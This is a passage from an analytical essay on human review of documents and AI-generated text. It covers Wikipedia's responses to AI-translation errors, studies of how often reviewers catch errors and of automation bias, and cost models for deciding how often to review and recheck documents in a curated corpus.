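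The check for unsupported facts compares a page with a digest of the source, so it can miss errors if the digest is wrong. Even with perfect digests, the Error Book would probably have accepted the Notre Dame results, because the program's output did show 20 answers out of 20, as the wiki claimed. A person had to ask whether the program was counting the right thing.

Rewriting sources as wiki pages can also lose information. On another test, the wiki scored slightly lower than the best competing system on questions about a single document (76.0% against 78.3%), though it scored higher on questions that draw on four or more documents (55.4% against 46.5%). Ming and colleagues attribute the lower score to small details that the rewritten pages leave out. A system that keeps the raw sources searchable could look those details up.

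### Errors in Wikipedia's AI-assisted translations

Wikipedia's volunteers face the same problem in public and on a far larger scale. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit organisation, pays people to use language models to translate articles between Wikipedia's language editions. In 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu describes checking some of these translations. One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but that page does not mention them. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list. Some had swapped sources or new sentences without sources, and an article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs that cited an unrelated source.

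Lebleu took the articles in the order they were listed rather than picking out bad examples, but a few articles are not enough to estimate an error rate.

Translations should be easier to check than most model-written text, because the reviewer can compare them with an original. OKA's translators were supposed to check articles against the cited sources, and senior editors looked at samples. OKA wrote in The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia, that clearer first drafts from newer models let translators spend less time rewriting and more time verifying. But Wikipedia editors complained that many translators had poor English or did not read through their work.

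Too little time may have been part of the problem. An OKA job advertisement mentioned 5 to 20 articles in a week of up to 40 hours, or two to eight hours per article at full time. OKA's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there is no quota, but some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked. An organisation that records hours and output can look for this pattern to decide whose work to check first.

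Wikipedia's editors chose to restrict individual translators and let the project continue. An OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for adding content that its sources don't support is blocked if it happens again. Editors may then delete that translator's contributions without checking each one, unless an experienced editor takes responsibility for them. This reverses the usual burden of proof, and editors can do it only because Wikipedia records who added what. OKA now has translators run each draft through a second model to look for differences from the original.

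### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

English Wikipedia's guideline now prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use models for translation, and they may accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing, after review, if the model adds no content of its own. The earlier guideline only prohibited using a model to write new articles from scratch. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the rule that replaced it in March 2026 also covers additions to existing articles.

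Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires an editor to review the output before it becomes an article. The editor must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, and must remove any fabricated content. The editor must also check the original article's sources, because an accurate translation repeats any errors in the original. Editors may put unreviewed output only in their own user pages or the drafts area, labeled as needing review by someone who knows both languages.

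The gate depends on editors' honesty, since people can paste model-written text into an article without declaring it. Other volunteers therefore look for problems afterwards. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the methods of WikiProject AI Cleanup, which Lebleu helped found. Volunteers start from suspicious phrasing, then check whether the citations support the text, who added it and what else that person has added recently. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, the German and French sources in a model-written passage were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different species. A high score from AI-detection software does not justify fast deletion on its own, because people sometimes write in the same style as models.

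Since August 2025, Wikipedia administrators have been able to delete obviously machine-generated, unreviewed articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Even so, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about model-written text were overwhelming editors before the March ban. Volunteers may need hours to check the sources of an article that a person can produce with a model in a minute. A ban lets them remove model-written text without first finding a specific error, but it also excludes model-written text that is accurate.

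Other language editions make their own rules. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban with the same two exceptions in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Welsh Wikipedia has far fewer articles, so the gain in coverage may justify more use of models. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project to create 1,000 biographies with AI under human oversight. Part of each article, including the box of basic facts, comes directly from Wikidata, an open database, so a model can't misstate those facts.

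Rules about who may write an article do not cover the sites it cites. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* reported that French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. The count does not show how many of the cited claims are false, but an editor who writes every sentence by hand can still introduce a fabricated claim by citing one of these sites. A model that later reads the article will find that claim in a human editor's words, with a footnote.

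## How reliably do people vet documents?

Vetting a document involves several tasks, and people do much better at some than at others, so no single catch rate describes human review as a whole. A Wikipedia editor who cites an AI-generated news site has misjudged a source. A translator who leaves in a citation to a page that never mentions the La Bourdonnaye family has failed to check a statement against its source. A reviewer can also approve an accurate document that is irrelevant or out of date.

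### Trustworthiness of a source

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information on social and political issues. The fact-checkers were the fastest and most accurate. Although historians evaluate sources for a living, they and the students often trusted a site because of features its owner could easily manipulate, such as an official look.

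Historians and students tended to judge a site by reading it. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new browser tabs to look up what others said about the site and its claims, a habit called lateral reading. This helps because a site's owner decides everything on the site but has little control over what other people write about it. For example, reading Germain's hot dog ranking closely can't establish whether the journalists in it ever ate the hot dogs, but searching for other reports of it might raise doubts. According to Digital Promise, the fact-checkers also spent longer than the other groups looking through search results before opening any.

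Lateral reading seems to be teachable. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites several earlier studies in which school and college students became better at evaluating online content after in-person lessons in fact-checkers' strategies. An organisation could therefore train the people who maintain its list of permitted sources. Lateral reading is less useful for approving internal documents, such as a refund policy that nobody outside the company has written about. The nearest equivalent is to ask the policy's owner.

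### Relevance and date

The best measurements of how well people judge relevance come from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to collect every study on a question. They may read thousands of abstracts and exclude those that don't meet written criteria. In 2020, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this screening in *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*. After a training exercise, 280 volunteers from 60 countries each screened 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. Gartlehner's team compared the volunteers' 24,942 decisions with two published reviews.

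A single reviewer missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5%. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* quotes 95% confidence intervals that correspond to miss rates of 9–19% for one reviewer and 1–5% for two. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, and a study was kept whenever either of them accepted it, they would miss 0.134², or 1.8%. The pair's rate may be higher because some abstracts mislead both reviewers, although a gap this small could also be chance.

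In a 2019 review of four evaluations, Waffenschmidt found that experienced reviewers working alone missed a median of 3% of the relevant studies, compared with 13% for less experienced reviewers. Only nine reviewers took part, and one screening by a less experienced reviewer missed 58%. Missed studies don't always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one analysis in which they made no difference and another in which single screening changed the conclusions substantially in three of six cases.

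Missing a study in these trials is like rejecting a useful document from a corpus, which lowers coverage. The trials provide less evidence about how often approvers let in documents that don't belong. They also don't measure whether people notice that a document is out of date, which may be impossible to tell from its text alone. An approver who reads only version 3 of the shop's refund policy can't know that version 4 exists, so catching outdated documents depends more on good records than on careful reading.

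### Statements and their sources

A person has to open a source to check whether a statement matches it, and few readers do. Users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

People open more sources when they have a reason to, but they still don't open many. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Click rates stayed below 25% for every system and were about 12% for ChatGPT. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people writing essays with a chatbot saw about 26 citations per session. In a version that hid the source details until the user clicked, they clicked about four times.

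People give more reassuring accounts of their own checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and 947 said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 said they always did. Professionals also reported gaps in the survey for *GhostCite* (2026), where 39 of 94 researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

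Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how well people check answers when they have the source. They recruited 162 people online to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A third of the participants received the whole article, a third the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third another model's explanation of the answer.

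Irons and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all judgements that were right, and acceptance, the share of all answers that people accepted. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the catch rate is

½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

With the whole article, for instance, accuracy was 85.7% and acceptance was 71.5%, which gives a catch rate of 74%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the same figures. The times are for correct judgements only.

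| What the person saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

People with the AI explanation missed most of the errors, yet they were as confident as the other participants. Their overall accuracy of 81% is a poor measure of how well they caught errors, because accepting nearly everything is right 70% of the time. The share of errors caught is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded people who had not opened the supporting material.

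People also catch some kinds of errors more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI system had supposedly read from the table. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the on-screen rules for which emissions count. Many of the legal research tools' errors were of this harder kind.

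### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its incorrect advice. Automation bias probably explains much of the harm that the AI explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

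Errors in ChatGPT's recommendations misled doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered error-free recommendations scored 85%. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

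One objection is that experiments exaggerate the problem because participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine, the three that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, while five used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. By this argument, an organisation's own staff should catch more errors than Irons and Beck's paid participants did.

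But doctors did badly on a task much like their daily work. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to fix each error adequately, according to Epocrates, so 25–35% succeeded. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reports. No real patients were waiting for these replies, which may have made the doctors less careful, but expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to catch errors reliably.

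### Rare errors and fading attention

Reviewers of a well-kept corpus can more easily miss the occasional bad document because almost all the others are acceptable. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people who monitor for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the monitoring goes on longer.

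A recent programming experiment suggests that attention can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. To find it, participants had to compare the code with the written requirements or run their own tests, much as a document reviewer has to compare a statement with its source. They resolved 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

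Participants caught 12 of 24 of these hidden defects when the defect came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people whose first three suggestions were all wrong also did no better afterward than people whose first three were all correct.

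Errors were more common in these three studies than they are in a good corpus. Four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were 30% of the answers in the study by Irons and colleagues and 22% of the drafts in Biro's simulation. If one document in a hundred is faulty, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than participants did in these studies.

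People sometimes find rare items reliably. For the review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers from the platform that Gartlehner and colleagues used screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). But they had written criteria for what to look for, and they could tolerate false alarms, letting through 695 records in all. A fabricated statement may be harder to find because it looks much like the correct ones around it.

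### What raises the catch rate

**A second reviewer.** If each of two reviewers has a catch rate of *c* and they make mistakes independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

Two reviewers who each had a catch rate of 41%, like the people who saw AI explanations, would together catch 65% if their misses were independent. The benefit is smaller when both tend to make the same mistakes. Most participants missed the emissions errors that required applying the rules, so a second person with the same background would probably miss many of them too. It makes sense to choose a second reviewer with different knowledge and to hide the first reviewer's verdict. In systematic reviews, the two people screen independently for this reason.

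The drug companies Bayer and Roche used language models to extract details from old reports of animal studies, such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software returned each value with the exact text behind it, the page number and the section name. Experts could check a value without searching the report, and could also see what kind of mistake the model had made. Sometimes it had relied on a section that did not contain the answer, for instance because the software had dropped the title page, which calls for a repair to the software. In other cases it had misread the right section, as when it took a reference to "Mauritian" monkeys as the name of their supplier. Such misreadings call for clearer instructions to the model.

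Vieira-Vieira and colleagues write that the quotations sped up human checking, but they did not measure by how much. At Bayer, an expert took 25 minutes to extract the details from each report by hand and the software took 1.6, but the software's time leaves out checking the results. The experiment by Irons and colleagues offers better evidence, because people with three passages were faster than people with the whole article and caught at least as many errors. For answers that combined several points, accuracy was highest with the whole article, but its lead over the passages was not statistically significant.

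Showing the text directly also removes the step that most readers skip. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to plain links because excerpts took less effort to check. In early sessions for *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people with the evidence on screen often read it and ignored the AI system's verdict. Software that assists reviewers should probably show them the evidence before its verdict.

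A quotation doesn't show what the model left out, so a reviewer who wants to find missing exceptions has to read the text around it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers did far better than in Biro's simulation, perhaps because clinicians remember the conversation. Even so, omissions may be especially hard for them to spot, since nothing on the page draws attention to what is missing.

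Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer of the wrong ones. The effect was small, but it is easy to avoid by letting reviewers flag a problem with one click and leaving the correction to someone else. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

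An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding documents or edits with deliberate errors to the review queue. It records where these are so that software can remove any the reviewers miss before they reach the search index. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48–85%. A precise estimate requires many more than 20.

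The estimate also shows roughly how many real errors remain. A reviewer who finds *r* real errors at a catch rate of *c* has probably missed about

*r*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

Estimating how many errors remain after review requires knowing what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and find 7 real ones, about 3 are left. The catch rate is also needed to work out whether review is worth its cost. A rate from another field is a poor substitute, since experts caught about a third of the errors or fewer in one setting and most of them in another.

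Telling reviewers which errors they missed may also make them more alert. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results halfway through. Their catch rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, although practice could explain some of the gain.

Errors inserted to test reviewers need to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught 82% of garbled numbers but 31% of misapplied rules, so a test that used only garbled numbers would overstate the share of errors reviewers catch if most real errors were misapplied rules.

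## When does oversight cost more than it saves?

An organisation that knows what share of faults its reviewers catch can compare the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. The dollar amounts and fault rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Reviewing one document

A review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *u* × *h* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the document is faulty, *d* is the catch rate, *u* is the number of answers a fault would spoil, *h* is the harm each spoiled answer does, and *c* is now the cost of the review.

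Suppose a reviewer whose time costs $40 an hour spends half an hour on each document, so the cost per review, *c*, is $20. The reviewer catches 80% of faults. An undetected fault would spoil 50 answers at $10 each, or $500, so reviewing a faulty document saves $400 on average. Review saves more than it costs if *p*, the share of documents that are faulty, is above 20/400, or 5%. If one document in a hundred is faulty, each review costs $20 and saves an average of $4.

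Traffic and harm affect this threshold most because they vary most. The threshold is 0.05% for a page whose fault would spoil 5,000 answers and 50% for one whose fault would spoil five. A perfect reviewer, by comparison, would lower it only from 5% to 4%. A document that is never used to answer a question isn't worth reviewing at any fault rate.

Harm is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so it can help to calculate how much harm would justify the review. At a fault rate of 1%, the review is worth its cost if a wrong answer does more than $50 of harm. A manager can often judge whether a wrong answer about refunds or drug doses would do more harm than that, even without an exact figure.

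Checking the answers might take no longer than checking the document. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people needed about 33 seconds to check an answer against three passages, so 50 answers would take about 28 minutes. But checking answers this way would not reveal errors in the document.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face a similar problem when parts arrive from suppliers. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces this rule to the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Baudin (2017) explains that Deming's tipping point between the two policies is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of missing a defect.

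The same rule follows for documents. Suppose a team has *n* documents and reviews a share *s* of them. Its total cost, counting both the reviews and the harm from faults that get through, is

*n* × [*puh* + *s*(*c* − *pduh*)].

If a review saves more than it costs, *c* − *pduh* is negative and each extra review lowers the total cost, so the team should review every document. If a review costs more than it saves, the team should review none. Reviewing half the documents never costs less than the cheaper of these two options. If the reviewer catches every fault, *d* is 1 and the threshold for *p* becomes *c*/(*uh*), which is Deming's ratio.

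This result depends on treating all the documents alike, and an organisation can usually do better. Suppose 100 documents come from a source with a 2% fault rate and another 100 from a source with a 12% fault rate. The average is 7%, so reviewing all 200 is worthwhile, since it costs $4,000 and saves $5,600. Reviewing only the second group costs $2,000 and saves $4,800, which raises the net gain from $1,600 to $2,800. For parts, Baudin similarly recommends accepting shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspecting every unit from new or doubtful suppliers until the quality improves.

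In acceptance sampling, a factory inspects a few items to decide whether to accept a whole shipment. Deming also denounced this as a waste of money. But a team that reviews nothing can't tell whether a trusted source has got worse, so it needs at least a few checks to keep its estimate of *p* up to date.

### Rejecting good documents

Reviewers also reject some documents that are correct. If they reject a share *f* of the good ones, and each of these mistakes loses answers worth *g*, a review pays only when

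*pduh* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fg*.

With *f* at 10% and *g* at $100, the threshold rises from 5% to 7.3%. A 10% rate is plausible because, in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the source text rejected about 10% or more of the correct answers.

When few documents in a corpus are faulty, reviewers can reject far more good documents than faulty ones. If 10 of 1,000 documents are faulty, a reviewer with these rates catches 8 of them and rejects 99 good ones. Losing those good documents may cause new fabrications, because a model that no longer finds the answer may make one up. A second review of the 107 rejected documents would cost $2,140, about a tenth of the cost of the first round, and could restore most of the good ones.

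### How often to recheck a document

A correct document can become wrong after its approval. Suppose faults arise at a rate of *r* per year and each costs *H* per year until somebody finds it. A team that rechecks the document every *T* years spends *c*/*T* per year on checks. On average, a fault arises halfway between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 years. The total yearly cost is

*c*/*T* + *rHT*/2.

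This is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rH*/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rH*)),

and the yearly cost at that interval is

√(2*crH*).

Suppose a check costs $20, one document in ten becomes faulty each year, and a fault spoils 40 answers a year at a cost of $10 each, so *H* is $400. The best interval between checks is then one year, and the document costs $40 a year.

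| Interval | Checks per year | Harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $80 | $5 | $85 |
| 6 months | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 1 year | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 2 years | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 4 years | $5 | $80 | $85 |

The estimates don't have to be precise, since an interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only a quarter. Because of the square root, a document whose faults do 100 times as much harm needs checking only 10 times as often, or about every five weeks.

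The formula holds only if every check finds the fault. If each check has an independent chance *d* = 80% of finding it, some faults last through several intervals, and the average duration rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). The best interval then falls to about ten months, and the yearly cost rises to about $49.

With perfect checks, a document whose answers are worth less than $40 a year costs more to keep and recheck than it brings in. The organisation can drop it or leave it unchecked for a while. The chance that an unchecked document is faulty grows by about ten percentage points a year, so the expected annual harm rises by about $40 each year. A document worth $30 a year stops being worth keeping after about nine months, so that would be a sensible time for it to expire.

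Scheduled rechecks are for changes that nobody reports. When the online shop shortened its refund period, the head of customer service knew the date in advance and could replace the document without waiting for a recheck.

### How many documents a team can maintain

Two reviewers who each do 4,000 half-hour checks a year have a combined capacity of 8,000. If 3,000 new documents arrive each year, 5,000 checks remain, enough to recheck 5,000 documents annually. More generally, a team with a yearly capacity of *K* checks and *A* new documents can maintain

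*N* = (*K* − *A*) × *T*

documents. With 6,000 documents and yearly rechecks, the two reviewers fall behind by 1,000 checks every year. If they accept all the new documents and never remove any, an empty corpus will grow past 5,000 in 20 months.

The team can handle more documents by rechecking each one less often, and at first this adds very little cost. It could recheck 6,000 documents every 14 months, which adds less than a dollar to the yearly cost of each document. With 10,000 documents, the interval is two years and the yearly cost is $50 per document. With 20,000, the interval is four years and the cost is $85. Choosing longer intervals is better than letting a backlog grow, because the team can then decide which documents wait.

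Longer intervals between rechecks don't help if new documents alone exceed the team's capacity, and submissions can grow quickly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that journals on the ScholarOne submission platform received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. With the same 33% rise, the two reviewers would receive about 4,000 new documents a year and have time to recheck only 4,000 others.

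### Web directories and an expert system

Before search engines became good, many people found websites through directories that editors compiled by hand. Volunteers at one directory, DMOZ, had listed more than four million sites by the end of 2003. In August 2006, it had about 7,330 active editors, so rechecking every listing once a year would have required each editor to check more than 500. A program flagged sites that had moved or disappeared, but an editor still had to decide what to do about them. In 2008, DMOZ removed all its links to individual CNN articles because they were out of date and not worth the effort to maintain. Yahoo, which ran a rival directory, passed some of the cost to site owners by charging $299 for a review.

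Yahoo closed its directory in 2014 and DMOZ closed in 2017. Search engines had begun to do the same job without editors, so fewer people used each listing. This decline was probably a bigger reason for the closures than the work of upkeep. When fewer people use a listing, the same amount of review prevents less harm.

XCON remained valuable even as it became harder to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used it from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how to assemble the machines. XCON was an expert system, a program that follows if-then rules written by people. Rules, like documents, become wrong when the products they describe change.

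Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of a system like XCON. XCON arrived from Carnegie Mellon University with about 750 rules, and DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about 60 a week.

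This upkeep could be very expensive and still be worthwhile. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. That is about $8,000 for each of the 3,100 changed rules.

DEC lacked trained people. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second system, XSEL, so DEC had to train others. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. An organisation whose reviewers need this much training has to start training them about a year before it needs them.

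XCON also became harder to change as it grew, and DEC developed a new programming language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. The capacity formula assumes instead that a check takes the same effort in a collection of any size. Growth should be less of a problem for a corpus of separate documents. A closely linked wiki may behave more like XCON, because one correction can affect many pages.

### Wikipedia's review backlogs

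Wikipedia's volunteers review new articles before search engines can index them. In 2022, more than 700 people had permission to do this, but about 25 of them did most of the reviewing, according to three people who had coordinated it at different times (MB, Novem Linguae and Kudpung, 2022). A reviewers' newsletter on Wikipedia's *User talk:Wugapodes* reports 2,000 new articles a week. If those 25 people handled just over half, each would have reviewed an average of more than 2,000 articles a year, which is half the full-time workload in the two-reviewer example. When a few of the busiest reviewers left, the backlog rose to nearly 16,000 articles.

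Volunteers also run backlog drives, in which they review as many articles as they can for a limited time. Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* reports that one October drive reduced the backlog from 11,626 to 7,609, but that it had grown to 13,650 by the time the next drive began in January 2024. A drive adds capacity only temporarily, so the backlog returns if new articles arrive faster than reviewers normally handle them.

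In 2017, when the backlog was in the tens of thousands, Wikipedia's editors tried to reduce the number of new articles by stopping new users from publishing directly, initially for six months. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, had opposed this. But The Signpost (2018) reports that the foundation's own analysis found no harm to editor retention and no significant loss of suitable articles, and the restriction became permanent. The backlog's later rise to nearly 16,000 suggests that limiting new articles isn't enough when reviewing depends on a few people.

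New users can instead submit drafts through Articles for Creation. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, estimated that monthly submissions rose by about 23% in 2025 compared with the earlier average. Reviews rose by about 25%, and the acceptance rate hardly changed. So reviewers roughly kept pace, although these figures omit drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review. The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, because users resubmitted some after a rejection. One document can therefore need several reviews, which the capacity formula doesn't allow for.

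A backlog may also hold back good documents more than bad ones. During a backlog drive in November 2023, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31%. Reviewers explained that they are more willing to review long or complicated drafts during drives, so good drafts that have been waiting get their turn.

A few reviewers still do much of the work. In *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*, Lumino, an agency that advises companies on Wikipedia, examined 1,009 drafts from late 2025 that had passed an initial screening. Eleven of the 219 reviewers handled about 40% of them. An organisation that relies on average capacity should also ask what would happen if its busiest reviewer left.

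Some backlogs do shrink. Wikipedia had 314,663 articles labelled as citing no sources in December 2010, and about 39,000 by early 2026 (SunloungerFrog, 2026, *Unreferenced articles backlog drive*). Clearing this backlog is easier than keeping a corpus current because an article leaves the list once someone adds a reference, and no recheck is due a year later. Even so, one article waited almost 25 years for its first source. The added reference may also fail to support the text, as Lebleu found in the translated articles.

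### The price of expert curation

EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, is unusual in having published its editorial costs. Professional curators read research papers and enter the findings in the database. Between 2011 and 2016, this work cost $2.1 million for 9,606 papers, or $219 per paper, according to *How much does curation cost?* (Karp, 2016). At American universities' rates, it would cost about $320 per paper. These figures exclude software, running the website and quality assurance. An earlier study put the database's error rate at 1.4%.

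EcoCyc's $219 is about eleven times the $20 in the illustrative review, but its curators write short reviews of genes and extract up to 350 kinds of data rather than just approving a document. If rechecking a document also cost $219, and the other figures stayed the same, the best interval between checks would be 3.3 years and the yearly cost $132. Expensive checks therefore make sense mainly for documents that many people use or whose errors do a lot of harm.

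Karp, who works on EcoCyc, argues that the cost of curation is tiny, at 0.088% of the cost of a typical research project that produces one paper. This shows that funders could afford curation, but it doesn't measure the benefit. The article *Biocuration* cites an independent survey that valued the benefits of one institute's biological databases at more than 20 times its direct operating cost. The survey covers the institute's whole service, so the return on curation alone could be higher or lower.

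Even valuable curation can lose its funding, because the people who benefit may not be the ones who pay. The US National Institutes of Health cut EcoCyc's grant by 18% and the grant for two related databases, MetaCyc and BioCyc, by 27%, according to *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation*. BioCyc turned to subscriptions to support its curation and operation (BioCyc, 2016). Relying on volunteers is also risky. An earlier project, the Genome Sequence Database, built a tool for scientists to contribute their own annotations, but few did, which helped end the project.

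Researchers publish so many papers about *E. coli* that EcoCyc must also choose which ones to curate, according to *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines*. EcoCyc was still curating by hand in 2021, as *The EcoCyc Database in 2021* describes.

### Do models bring the cost of upkeep near zero?

Karpathy argues that a wiki written by a model stays maintained because the cost of maintenance is "near zero". This is plausible for the bookkeeping, but the claim leaves out the time he spends reading the summaries and checking the updates.

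One source may change 10 to 15 pages. If a person needs two minutes to check each page, checking them all takes 20 to 30 minutes. At $40 an hour, that costs $13 to $20, about as much as the illustrative review of a whole document.

Faster writing can increase the total amount of checking. Suppose an update takes an hour by hand, with 40 minutes to write and 20 to check. If a model does all the writing, the human time falls by two thirds. But if people then make three times as many updates because writing is so easy, checking them takes an hour. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* (2016) warned that tools which automate small parts of a curator's work may not reduce the total cost much. Today's models automate a much larger part, but the saving still depends on how much checking remains.

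Whether a person should do this checking depends on who uses the wiki. A two-minute check costs about $1.33. If a page will inform two private answers, and an error in either would waste $1 of the owner's time, the check is worth its cost only when the update has at least an 83% chance of being wrong. If the page will inform 50 answers to customers, and an error would do $10 of harm in each, the threshold falls to 0.33%. An owner of private notes can therefore reasonably leave most updates unchecked, but a company that publishes answers from a similar wiki usually can't.

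Having the model check the wiki also costs money, and two commenters on Karpathy's post, lidorshimoni and hmbseaotter, point out that full checks become expensive as a wiki grows. Comparing every page with every other takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 pages and 499,500 for 1,000. Hmbseaotter compares only changed pages and the pages linked to them, and runs a full check after large additions or on request.

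Upkeep comes closest to zero when scripts copy facts from a reliable source. Distorx, whose scripts refresh notes on a computer network, reports that the collection stays current without manual work and that one run reduced the share of notes that no other note links to from about 31% to 19%. That share measures how well the notes are organised, not whether they are correct.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is a much larger test. A model writes the articles and decides whether to accept readers' corrections. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the site had more than six million articles by August 2026. If each reviewer could check 4,000 articles a year, rechecking them all annually would take 1,500 full-time reviewers. In the first few months, the model decided on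 a typical suggestion in about three minutes.

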